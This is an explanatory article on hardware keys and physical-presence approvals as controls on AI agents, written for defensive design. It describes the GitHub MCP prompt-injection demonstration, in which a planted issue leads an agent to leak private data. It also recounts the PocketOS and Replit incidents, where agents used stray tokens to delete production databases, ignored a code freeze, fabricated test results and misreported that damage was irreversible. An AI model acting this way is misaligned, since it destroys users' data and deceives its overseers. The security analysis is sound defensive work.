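# Security keys, hardware security modules and physical presence as controls on AI agents

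## What a hardware check adds when software acts for people

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions through software tools and online accounts. It may send mail, pay an invoice, change a company's servers or publish code, usually for a person who is not watching each step. Engineers designed most of those accounts for people, but any program that has the password or access token can use them. Two kinds of hardware can tighten control over this access. A security key is a small device that holds cryptographic keys and signs only after someone touches it. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs on request without releasing them. Organisations have long used both to protect logins, payments and software releases. The same hardware can also make chosen agent actions impossible until a person does something physical.

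A hardware check does add protection when software acts for people, but the protection is narrower than it sounds. Its limits depend on how the agent gets its authority.

### What an agent inherits

Here, "agent" means the AI system and every process it starts. A coding agent that runs a test suite launches other programs with the same permissions, and the agent's own safeguards do not monitor what those programs do. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes the credentials typically within reach on a developer's machine: a key for logging in to remote servers, a personal access token for the code-hosting site GitHub, a cloud provider's command-line profile, and a publishing token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Nobody issued these credentials to the agent; they were already in the environment when it started.

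All of these are usually bearer secrets, meaning passwords, tokens or key files that work for whoever holds a copy. A service that receives one checks only that it is valid, so it cannot distinguish the user who created a token from an agent that found it in a configuration file or a remote thief. The logs show one account doing everything, and nobody can prove afterwards which actions the person chose. Theft is also hard to notice, because copying a secret leaves the original in place. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using AI command-line tools already installed there to search for them.

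Credentials can also be misused without being stolen. An agent that gets out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to confine it, can use whatever credentials it finds outside. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that sandbox-breaking has become less common in at least one recent model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

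### How common static secrets are

The best-known figures concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a model actions on another system, such as a database or a code host, and carries them out, generally with a credential. Ganesan repeats three figures for open-source MCP servers: 88% require credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application a limited token without sharing a password.

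The numbers come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a survey by the security company Astrix, and are less reliable than their decimal places imply. Skverer's team collected 5,205 GitHub repositories through searches that favoured popular projects. It then used a language model to classify the information about credentials in each README, the developer's introduction to the project. The team did not analyse the code. About 30% of the repositories were not real MCP servers, so the percentages probably describe some 3,600 to 3,800 servers. Skverer also doubts the 88%, because the model may have counted pages that mention credentials only in passing. The survey labelled 26.4% of servers "unknown". Astrix also sells a product for managing such credentials.

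Still, static secrets would remain more common than OAuth even if every server in the unknown group used OAuth. The OAuth share would then be about 35%, compared with 53% for static secrets. A 2026 survey by the security company GitGuardian, which Ganesan cites, also suggests that static secrets are common. It found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid.

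Habit explains part of this. Skverer notes that almost all the first sample servers used broad, non-expiring credentials, and thousands of developers followed the samples. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) gives another reason. MCP gained support for OAuth in March 2025, but many of the services behind the servers do not offer it, so users have to supply an API key instead. Of the servers in Skverer's survey that use API keys, 79% read the key from an environment variable, which a program normally passes on to every process it starts.

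OAuth tokens can be narrow in scope and short-lived, which limits the damage if one is stolen, but Ganesan points out that by default they are bearer tokens too. A thief with a copy can use one until it expires.

### Prompt injection and the 2025 GitHub case

Even if nobody ever copied a token, an agent could still do harm with it, because agents read text that strangers write. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model is supposed to treat as data, such as a web page or a bug report, so that the model follows them. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Prompt injection is harder to prevent, because a language model takes in instructions and data as one unstructured stream.

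The standard example is Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), which describes an attack staged by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, two researchers at the Zurich security company. They set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones, then connected an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to it through GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or comment) on a public repository, and the researchers opened one containing instructions for an agent. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted instructions, fetched material from the private repositories and published it on the public one in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The published material included the name of a private project, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to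 South America. The account was created for the demonstration, and no outsider lost data.

*Attack via GitHub MCP server*, published by heise, explains that the server works through the user's account, so the agent could reach whatever the user could. No component had malfunctioned. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching the server.

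Security engineers call a component in the agent's position a confused deputy. It has real authority, and someone who lacks that authority induces it to act on their behalf. The stranger who writes the issue cannot read the private repositories, but the agent can, so the stranger only needs to get the agent to act. Even a perfect defence against copying credentials would not have stopped this attack, because no credential was stolen. The token was genuine, its owner had issued it, and every request came from the right program on the right machine.

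In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the software developer Simon Willison identifies three conditions that make such attacks work: the agent can see private data, it reads text from attackers, and it can send data out. Removing any one of them stops the attack. Invariant Labs recommended limiting agents to the repositories they need, for example by allowing an agent to access only one repository per session. In August of the same year, GitHub (2025) began scanning agents' tool calls on public repositories for leaked secrets. This closes off a common way of losing tokens, but it would probably have missed the leak in the demonstration, which exposed a salary rather than a token.

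Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, also asks the user by default to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs remarks that many users choose "Always Allow" instead. DevClass adds that even without that setting, the prompt protects only users who check every detail of every action.

A prompt of this kind is also weak because it is software running alongside the agent it restrains. Ganesan lists exploits from 2025 and 2026, including some in which settings files inside a repository bypassed coding agents' trust prompts. The exploits worked because the controls ran inside the agent, where the content it was reading could disable them. A check that the agent's inputs cannot disable has to run outside the agent, such as on a separate device.

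### Keys, challenges and signatures

The devices all use public-key cryptography, which replaces a secret known to both sides with a pair of related keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can check them but not make them.

1. The device creates a key pair. It keeps the private key and gives the public key to the service, which stores it with the user's account.
2. When someone wants to log in, the service sends a challenge, a random value that it has not used before.
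3. The device signs the challenge with the private key and returns the signature.
4. The service checks the signature against the stored public key, and checks that the challenge is the one it has just sent.

The private key never crosses the network, and it need never enter the memory of the computer where the agent runs. Someone who records the exchange cannot reuse it, because the next challenge will be different. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, states that a digital signature protects the authenticity and integrity of data but does not prevent replay, in which someone sends the same signed message again, so the challenge is essential.

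A signature also covers exact data, so the check fails if one character changes after signing. A device can therefore approve an action as well as a login, because the signed data can include a description of the action.

None of this helps if the private key sits in an ordinary file. Anyone who copies the file can answer challenges from then on, which makes the key a bearer secret like any other. Protection therefore depends on where the key is stored and what has to happen before it signs.

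### Devices and rules

A security key generates private keys inside itself, offers no command for reading them out, and signs only after a touch. It follows the standards of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. The browser, rather than the user, supplies the site's address, so a credential for one site cannot sign for another, which defeats imitation websites. The signed response also contains flags that record whether someone touched the device and whether it checked a PIN or biometric. Because each use needs a gesture, an agent cannot operate the device alone. Ganesan treats this as the obstacle to giving agents the passkeys that people use, and it is one for an agent that makes hundreds of routine calls an hour. But the requirement is useful for the few actions that nobody wants an agent to take unsupervised, because a person has to be present for each one.

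An HSM is the counterpart for servers. It can sign many requests with nobody present, so it suits automated work. An intruder who copies the server's disk does not get the key. But any software with permission to call the HSM, including software acting on a stranger's instructions, can have it sign anything its rules allow. On its own, an HSM prevents key theft but does not solve the confused deputy problem. Ganesan concedes that key-holding chips in laptops have much the same limit, since they keep the key from being copied but most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process asked for a signature.

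Two-person rules concern people more than devices. An action goes ahead only if two named approvers agree to it. In the general form, which engineers call a quorum, M people out of a group of N must agree. A service can enforce such a rule by counting valid signatures from different people's keys. The rule covers cases that a single touch of a key cannot, such as a careless, pressured or dishonest approver. Ganesan's threat model explicitly excludes an approver who knowingly approves something harmful. Under a two-person rule, that approver would need a second person to collude or be deceived.

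Touching a security key is a test of physical presence, which requires an event that no program can cause by running, such as a finger touching a sensor or a key turning in a lock. NIST calls the login version authentication intent, gives a button press as an example, and describes it as a countermeasure against malware that would use a person's computer to log an attacker in without that person's knowledge. A well-behaved agent on a user's desktop often has the same powers as that malware. If it can read the screen, move the pointer and type, then a dialog box asking "Are you sure?" is very weak evidence that a human answered. The touch sensor on a security key sends its signal to the chip inside the key without involving the computer. The person has to be at the device, but the agent may be running in a data centre a thousand miles away.

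### What "cannot spoof" means

Software cannot produce a security key's signature without the device, or the required touch without a person. When a service receives a valid signature on a fresh challenge from a registered key, it can conclude that this key signed after the service issued the challenge, and that someone touched the key before it signed.

The signature does not show what the person saw on the screen or what they thought the touch meant. If the device checked only for presence, the signature also does not show who the person was.

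Software can still get around this control without forging anything. It can request approval as often as the surrounding system permits, and someone who has already touched the key twenty times that day may not study the next request. It can also misdescribe the action. Most security keys have no screen, so the description appears on a computer that the agent may control, and it may not match the data sent to the key. Or the software can wait for the person to log in for their own reasons. After a login, the service normally gives the browser a session token, which is a bearer secret, so a program that can read the token does not need the key.

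In the GitHub demonstration, a security key on the owner's login would have made no difference, because the agent was using a token that already existed. Requiring a touch for each new pull request on a public repository would have paused the agent before it published, and the outcome would then have depended on whether the owner read the proposed text before touching the key. By then, the agent would already have read the private files.

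Even in its exact form, the claim assumes, among other things, that the hardware is sound. The device must generate its keys properly, never release them and never sign without the gesture, and the signature scheme must be secure. A remote service cannot inspect any of this. It can ask for attestation, a signed statement from the device about what kind of device it is or how it protects its keys, but as Ganesan says, the service must then trust the manufacturer.

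The claim also assumes that the service refuses to act when a signature is missing or wrong, since the device only signs. The service has to verify the signature against the right public key, confirm that the challenge is fresh and that the signed site address is its own, check the flags, and reject revoked credentials. The touch adds no protection if the service skips these checks, or if it will perform the same action for anyone who presents an old API token by another route. The worm that spread through npm in 2025 and 2026 did so with publishing tokens that worked from any machine.

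Finally, the approver has to understand the request. This is the weakest of the assumptions, and better hardware can only partly strengthen it. A device can show the approver the true request, but it cannot make them read it or foresee its consequences. Ganesan's design, which nobody has yet built in full, sends high-risk actions to a person for approval with a summary of exactly what they are signing. Ganesan leaves it to user studies to determine whether people would review these summaries carefully.

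## Deciding which actions need a physical approval

Each request for a touch takes someone's time, and a person who gets many will probably read each one less carefully. A designer therefore has to require a touch for only a small number of actions and leave the rest to other controls. The designer should choose these actions before choosing the hardware, because the choice depends on what the agent can do and how much damage it could cause.

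### Listing what the agent can cause

The list of actions that need physical approval should start from the credentials the agent inherits rather than the tools its designer meant it to use. For each credential, the designer looks up which requests the service accepts and writes down those that delete, pay, publish, deploy or change access.

Many of the actions that might need approval can be taken away from the agent instead. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the software security foundation OWASP's list of risks in applications built on language models, describes an assistant that summarises a user's mail. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the extension its developer chose can also send them, so a malicious email could induce it to forward private mail to an attacker. The developer could choose an extension that only reads, log in with a read-only permission, or make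 the user press "send" on every message. The first two require nothing further from the user, while the third takes a little time for every message. Approval makes sense for actions that the agent needs to start but that nobody wants it to finish alone.

### Five questions about each action

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Five questions are more useful for deciding which actions need a physical approval.

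*Can someone undo it?* The only good evidence that an action can be undone is a restore that someone has carried out. A statement in the documentation is weaker evidence, and the agent's own opinion is weaker still.

*How large could the loss be?* The estimate should include losses to customers and other outsiders, and should reflect a bad case rather than a typical one. Irreversibility alone is a poor reason to interrupt someone for approval, since a sent email can't be recalled but most emails do no harm.

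*Would anyone notice in time?* If an agent deletes a production database, the live one that customers depend on, people notice within minutes, but they may not notice that an old archive is gone until an auditor asks for it. The joint guidance includes a scenario in which a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission. Deleting the logs does little direct damage, but it removes the record that would have revealed everything else. The agencies therefore want a person to review every request to delete logs before it is carried out.

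An action that an agent takes 300 times a day is a bad candidate for a touch, however risky it is. Narrower permissions, a rate limit, or limits that a person signs in advance will protect better. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. Agents built on the same model may miss the same problems, so their agreement is probably worth less than the same number of independent approvals.

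Physical approval makes sense for actions that change access, approval rights or safeguards, such as adding a login key, widening a token's permissions, registering a new approver's security key, or switching off logs or backups. These changes are dangerous mainly because of what the agent, or someone who controls it, can do afterwards without asking. Editing certain text files can have the same effect with coding agents, because many read a rules file at the start of each session, and build systems run workflow files automatically, often with access to an organisation's secrets. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends that a developer explicitly approve any change an agent makes to its own rules file. It also recommends approval gates before agents in a build system can push code, change workflows or reach sensitive resources.

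People should decide in advance which actions need a physical approval. The joint guidance leaves decisions about when to require approval to designers and operators, not the agent. An agent that has misunderstood an action will probably misjudge its risk too.

### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder's public statement describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026 (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential that did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway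 a single volumeDelete request for the volume, which held the production database.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to erase the backups on the volume too. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

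Requiring a physical approval for volumeDelete would very probably have prevented this, provided that Railway's own servers had refused to act without it. Nobody had asked for a deletion, so a request to approve one would have been a surprise. The wording of the request would have mattered a lot, though. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but if the agent did guess this, a request in its words would have repeated the error, and a busy person might well have approved deleting a staging volume. Railway hosted the volume, so it was much better placed to describe what the deletion would destroy.

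The location of the check mattered just as much. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company's web dashboard already allowed 48 hours to reverse such a deletion, while the API, which the agent used, deleted immediately. Requiring a touch only in the dashboard would not have prevented the deletion.

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or confirming by text message, email or another separate channel. But an agent can type a name, and it can read an emailed code if it has access to the user's mailbox. A touch on a security key would meet Crane's requirement because an agent cannot perform it.

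Railway instead changed its programming interface so that it, too, waits 48 hours before making a deletion final. Unlike a compulsory touch, this delay doesn't stop deployment scripts, which use the same interface with nobody present. It would also have worked in this case, because Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But a delay doesn't help if nobody notices the deletion in time, or if the agent can cut the delay short. Once a service offers an undo period, ending that period early is the action that most needs a touch.

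The two accounts differ on the tokens and the backups. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for a single workspace or project and says this one had the broadest scope, though he concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Crane believed the backups were gone because they were on the same volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies elsewhere. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. But for more than a day, nobody could tell Crane whether that was possible.

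Creating the token was a change of authority, so under the fifth question it should require an approval. A touch would have achieved nothing, because Crane wanted a token and would have touched the key. A plain statement that the token could delete every volume in the account might have helped, since Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known this.

### Replit, and a deletion with no service to ask

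The best-known earlier case is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a platform where people create software largely by describing it. He then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted the app's live database anyway. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry attributes the loss to unauthorised destructive commands. It adds that Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, and that the agent also produced fake data and fabricated test results.

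The freeze was an instruction to a model that still had working access to the live database. If the database had rejected destructive commands without a signed approval, Lemkin would presumably have declined to give one. Having the platform enforce the freeze and require a touch to lift it would have been even less work, because it needs one approval per freeze instead of one per command. Neither measure would have prevented the fake data and test results, since an agent can invent those without any operation that a service would classify as dangerous.

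The agent also said that the deletion could not be undone, and Lemkin seems to have believed it. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covers database changes. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data. In both incidents, the people affected were wrong about whether the damage could be reversed when it mattered most. Here the mistake made the damage look worse than it was. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, because it would lead a designer to leave an irreversible action unguarded.

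Some deletions have no point at which a physical approval could be required. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* (2026), a security vendor's guide, reports that in December 2025 a developer asked Google's coding assistant to clear a project's cache, and it deleted the entire D: drive. The command ran with the developer's permissions and didn't pass through a separate service that could require a signature. Unlike a security key, isolating the agent and keeping backups on another machine would help here.

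### What the official guidance requires

The five governments' guidance would have covered the PocketOS deletion. It recommends requiring human approval before agents carry out high-impact actions, such as system resets, sending data outside the network and deleting critical records. It also recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would leave few actions to approve.

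The agencies do not specify any hardware for the person approving an action. They want agents to present fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged request, and authorised commands to be signed. Those measures help a service establish which agent is calling and whether anyone has altered a command, but not whether a person agreed to it. An organisation could therefore follow the advice on human approval with a button in a chat window.

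OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency likewise recommends human approval for high-impact actions without naming a device. It allows developers to put the approval either in the service that performs the action or in the extension that the agent calls. Approval in the extension is much weaker if the agent can reach the service by another route, as an agent did at PocketOS. However, the entry also recommends that services check every request against policy themselves instead of relying on a model to decide what is allowed.

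OWASP has since moved excessive agency from sixth in its 2025 list to third in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on thousands of real security incidents. The foundation also has a separate list for agents. A summary of that list by the security vendor Akto, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, recommends additional approval for destructive or high-impact actions.

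NIST's work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper that outlines a project and consists mostly of questions for industry. According to a comment submitted by the company Pindrop, one of these questions is how to tie an agent's identity to a human's when a person authorises an action.

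NIST's *Back to the Future* warns against asking people for approval too often. It compares agents that constantly request permission to attackers who send login prompts until the victim accepts one. People who learn to click "allow" to keep their work moving no longer provide the accountability that the approval was supposed to create. This is a reason to require approval for only a few actions, whether people approve by clicking or by touching a security key.

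IT Brief New Zealand's *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions* (2026) describes a commercial design from March 2026 in which IBM's agents do the work, the identity company Auth0 sends the approval request, and a person confirms it with a YubiKey, Yubico's security key. The suggested uses are large payments, deploying production code, access to sensitive data, procurement and the approval of new suppliers, and security responses that could interrupt a service. Yubico has an obvious interest in requiring YubiKeys. The examples omit deletion and permission changes, which are two of the strongest candidates for physical approval.

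The case for hardware therefore depends on the threat rather than on this guidance. If the agent can operate the screen where the approval button appears, a click does not show that a person approved. A button on a separate, well-protected device that the agent cannot operate may be enough.

### OpenAI's login rule

In July 2026, OpenAI began requiring members of Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security researchers and defenders, to log in to ChatGPT with hardware-backed passkeys, according to Chong (2026) in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, on Yubico's blog. This requirement applies at login rather than to the approval of individual actions. A passkey is a FIDO credential that replaces a password, and here a physical device protects its private key.

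The rule makes it harder for an outsider to take over a member's account, which is a sensible aim where the account gives access to something dangerous. But the rule protects only the login, not individual actions taken afterward, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. The PocketOS agent, like the one in the GitHub demonstration, used an existing token and never had to log in.

### A worked example

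As an illustration, suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day and each approval takes about two minutes of someone's time, which costs $2 at $60 an hour.

| Kind of action | Number per day | Daily cost of approving all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and reversible edits | 1,900 | $3,800 |
| Changes to shared systems | 80 | $160 |
| Deployments | 15 | $30 |
| Deletions, payments and permission changes | 5 | $10 |

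Approving every action would take almost 67 hours a day, the full working time of more than eight people, while approving only the last group would take ten minutes a day.

To decide between them, let p be the chance that a request is bad, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that the approver catches it, and c the cost of asking. Without an approval, the expected loss from one request is p × L. With an approval it falls to p × L × (1 − d), but the company also pays c. The approval is worth having when

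p × L × d > c.

If p = 0.001 and d = 0.5, one request in a thousand is bad and the approver catches half of the bad ones. For a deletion that could cost $200,000, the approval avoids an expected loss of $100 and costs $2. For an edit that could cost $50, it avoids an expected loss of 2.5 cents and costs the same $2. With these values of p and d, the break-even loss is $4,000.

If an undo period reduces the possible loss from $200,000 to $2,000, the formula gives an expected saving of only $1 per approval, which is less than the approval costs. The company should then let the deletion proceed without an approval and protect the step that makes it permanent.

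One weakness of the formula is that it treats each approval separately, although the same person has to review them all. Suppose that each of the 80 changes to shared systems could cost $5,000. Requiring approval for one avoids $2.50 in expected losses and costs $2, so requiring it for all 80 appears to save $40 a day. But the extra requests may make the approver less careful. Leaving deployments aside, approvals for only the five most serious actions save $490 a day after costs when d is 0.5. If adding the other 80 lowers d to 0.3, approvals for all 85 save only $250. A later section discusses measuring the real value of d.

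### When the estimates are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows p or L. Public reports describe agents that deleted databases but don't count the similar tasks that ended without trouble, so they don't give a failure rate. The value of p also depends on more than the agent, because an attacker who can plant instructions will aim for the most damaging actions, which makes p highest where L is highest. L can change a great deal even after the event, as it did for Crane when three months of missing records were recovered.

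The objection is weaker at the extremes. In the $200,000 case, the approval would still break even with one bad request in 50,000, instead of one in 1,000. In the $50 case, about one request in 12 would have to be bad before asking made sense. Rough guesses are good enough to decide these two cases, but not the deployments and shared changes in the middle, where a company might reasonably start with reviews and rollbacks and add approvals if those fail.

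For the most serious actions, a designer can skip the estimates and require a person to physically approve any change of authority and any action that is both irreversible and potentially damaging. The loss from a change of authority is especially hard to estimate because it depends on everything the new permission makes possible. Such changes are also usually rare, so requiring approval for all of them adds few requests.

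The rule still needs some judgement about the size of an action, or it would cover every outgoing email. It also needs a running total. If payments above $5,000 require a touch, an agent can make ten payments of $4,900 without one unless the service adds them up. Similarly, if the service checks only for the deletion of whole tables, an agent can empty a table one row at a time.

Finally, the list goes out of date whenever a provider adds a new kind of request or someone stores a broader token. A service that allows every request not on its list will miss these changes. Refusing unfamiliar requests until someone has classified them is safer, although it will sometimes delay harmless work.

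## Choosing the approver's device

Once a designer has a short list of actions that need approval, someone has to choose how approvers will confirm them. The options include a security key, a phone, a laptop's fingerprint reader and a passkey in a password manager. Each can send the service a valid signature with a flag indicating that a person was present. With some of them, software could set an identical flag when nobody is there.

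Almost all of these devices use the same two standards, WebAuthn and the Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP). WebAuthn, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines what passes between the service, the browser and the device. CTAP, from the FIDO Alliance, covers the link between a computer and a separate device such as a security key. The current version of WebAuthn, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), is the third and became final on 25 August 2026.

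### Registering a device

An approver registers a device with the service before using it to approve anything.

1. The service sends the approver's browser a random challenge, the account's details, a site identifier and a list of the signature algorithms it accepts, in order of preference.
2. The browser checks that the page has a right to the site identifier, which is a domain name. A page at login.example.com may use login.example.com or example.com, but not com or another company's domain.
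3. The browser writes a short record, the client data, containing the challenge, the type of request and the page's real address. It sends the device the site identifier and a hash of the client data. A hash is a short value computed from a longer text, and any change to the text changes the hash.
4. The approver touches the device, and also enters a PIN or scans a finger if the service asked for that.
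5. The device creates a key pair for this service alone. It returns the public key, an ID for the new credential, the flags, a code for its own make and model and, if the service asked for one, an attestation statement.
6. The service checks the challenge, the address, the flags and the attestation, then stores the public key with the approver's account.

The identifier chosen in step 2 affects security because a credential for example.com works from any page under that domain, which could include an old marketing site that nobody maintains. An approval service is safer with a narrow identifier, such as approve.example.com, and a strict list of the page addresses it accepts.

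### Signing an approval

When an agent requests a listed action, the service sends a new challenge and the IDs of the credentials it will accept. The browser writes new client data and passes the hash to the device. The device looks up the credential, confirms that it belongs to the site identifier in the request, waits for the touch and computes

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data)).

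The symbol ‖ means the device joins the two pieces end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 32-byte output. The device writes the authenticator data itself. This data is normally 37 bytes long: 32 for a hash of the site identifier, one for the flags and four for a counter that rises with each signature. A security key therefore normally signs 69 bytes.

Those 69 bytes contain no readable description of the action. The device receives only a hash of the client data, so even a key with a screen could not show the approver what they are agreeing to. To fix this, the service has to tie the action's details to the signed data, and the approver needs a trusted display, meaning a screen that the agent cannot alter.

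W3C sets out 25 steps for the service to follow when a response arrives. The service checks the signature, challenge, page address, site identifier and flags. It also checks that the client data has the type for signing, so nobody can pass off a registration as an approval, and compares the counter with the last value it saw. If the counter has not risen, two copies of the private key may be in use, although W3C cautions that a faulty device or responses arriving out of order can also cause this. The comparison is useless for devices that leave the counter at zero.

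The protection against imitation websites works only if the browser supplies the page's true address. An agent that controls the approver's computer could run a different program in place of the browser and supply any address. It would still need the approver to touch the key, but it could try to get that touch while the approver thought they were logging in to something else. An approver is therefore better off using a computer that the agent does not run on.

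### What the presence and verification flags mean

A user presence test gives only a yes-or-no result and, under W3C's definition, involves no biometric recognition or PIN. If an approver leaves a key plugged into a laptop, a colleague can touch it, and the service will receive the same response as if the approver had touched it.

User verification is a local check of a PIN, fingerprint or face. The service never receives the PIN or fingerprint, only a second flag showing whether the check passed. W3C says this flag does not give the service "a concrete identification of the user". Two verified responses from the same credential indicate the same user, but the standard treats everyone who has enrolled a fingerprint on the device or knows its PIN as one user.

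The organisation therefore has to link the credential to a named employee by checking who the approver is, handing over the device and forbidding sharing. In *Digital Identity Guidelines*, NIST's rules for logging in to US government systems, Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) say that the protections address stolen credentials and that few technical controls can detect people who share them willingly.

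A PIN also protects less against an agent than against a thief. Most security keys have no keypad, so the approver types the PIN on the computer, where malicious software could record it. The software could later enter the PIN itself, and a touch from anyone would then complete the approval. A key with its own fingerprint reader avoids this.

Three details of WebAuthn can weaken the flags if the service's developers overlook them. First, a service can mark verification as required, preferred or discouraged, and the default is "preferred". Under that setting, W3C tells the service to ignore the verification flag, so a response without verification still passes. An approval service that relies on verification must set it to "required" and reject any response that lacks it.

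W3C also warns services not to rely on the first report of verification from a credential, because they have no reason yet to trust the device's check. If an approver registers a key that has no PIN and then loses the key, whoever finds it could set a PIN and pass verification from then on. Requiring verification at registration, with a colleague watching, prevents this.

WebAuthn Level 3 adds what W3C calls conditional registration, which lets a service ask the browser to create a passkey without a prominent prompt if the user has already agreed to have one. The device may skip the presence test, and the service then skips its own check of the presence flag. This is convenient for moving ordinary users from passwords to passkeys, but an approver's credential should never be created without a touch. Signing always requires a presence test.

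### Why the service has to check the type of device

W3C defines an authenticator, its term for whatever holds the keys and signs, as something "existing in hardware or software". It may be a program on the user's computer, and it may even keep the keys on a remote server. Such a program can generate a key pair, set both flags and sign even when no one is there. The response will still pass all the service's checks on an approval, because the signature is valid under the public key that the service stored.

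W3C acknowledges that the flags are only as trustworthy as the device that sets them. If the authenticator is part of the browser, its report of a touch may be no more reliable than anything else the browser sends. A report from a separate device with secure hardware can be much more reliable, but the service receives it in the same format.

The choice of device matters most when the agent can reach the page for registering devices. An agent working in an approver's logged-in account could register a software authenticator and use it to approve its own requests. Registering a device changes what can approve requests, so the service should require a touch on a key it already trusts. The service should also refuse software authenticators, which it can do only by checking attestation.

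In the usual form of attestation, the manufacturer gives each device an attestation key. At registration, the device uses this key to sign the new public key together with the code for its make and model. The service checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer. It can get the manufacturers' root certificates and information about each model from a database that the FIDO Alliance runs. The service can't rely on the model code without the signature, because any program can send the code of a well-known security key.

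According to W3C, a service has no information about where a credential came from if it receives self-attestation or no attestation at all. In self-attestation, the device signs with the new credential's own private key, which any program can do.

A service that needs a physical gesture should therefore request attestation, verify it, check the model against a short list of approved devices and refuse everything else. W3C recommends refusing a device whose attestation is not trustworthy, but also permits the service to register it as if it had used self-attestation. An approval service must not use that exception. It also should not rely on WebAuthn's hint that it expects a security key, because the browser can ignore the hint and, without attestation, the service might accept a passkey from a password manager. A login rule such as OpenAI's, which Chong described, is hard to enforce against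 a determined user without checking attestation.

Attestation requires the service to maintain the list of models, and some people will own devices that are not on it. That may be a good reason for a public website with millions of users not to use it, but maintaining the list is a small job when there are only a dozen approvers and their employer buys the keys.

Attestation usually identifies a device's model but not the individual device, because manufacturers protect privacy by giving a whole batch the same attestation key. If someone extracted that key from one device, software could pass as any device in the batch. WebAuthn allows a separate enterprise form of attestation that includes a serial number, so a company can accept only the security keys it has handed out. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* reports that this version of the YubiKey's internal software can store up to 16 site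 identifiers for enterprise attestation, up from two. That makes it easier to use the same security key with both a test system and the real one.

### Device-bound and synced passkeys

A device-bound passkey keeps its private key on one device, while a synced passkey is copied between a user's devices through an account or a password manager. WebAuthn distinguishes them with two more flags. The first shows whether the credential can be backed up, and it can't change after registration. The second shows whether a backup currently exists. For an approver, the service should accept only credentials whose first flag shows that they can't be backed up. Software could set this flag falsely too, so the service has to combine it with attestation.

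A touch is weaker evidence that the approver was present if their passkey syncs between devices. Someone who takes over the account that syncs the passkey may be able to add their own phone and produce a valid approval with their own touch. Approvals made with a synced passkey are therefore no more secure than the account's recovery process or the least secure device on the account, which could be the computer where the agent runs.

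NIST draws the same line at the highest of its three levels for logins. The differences that matter here are as follows.

| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication intent | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Private key that can leave the device | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Resistance to imitation websites | Not required | Recommended, and the service must offer it | Required |

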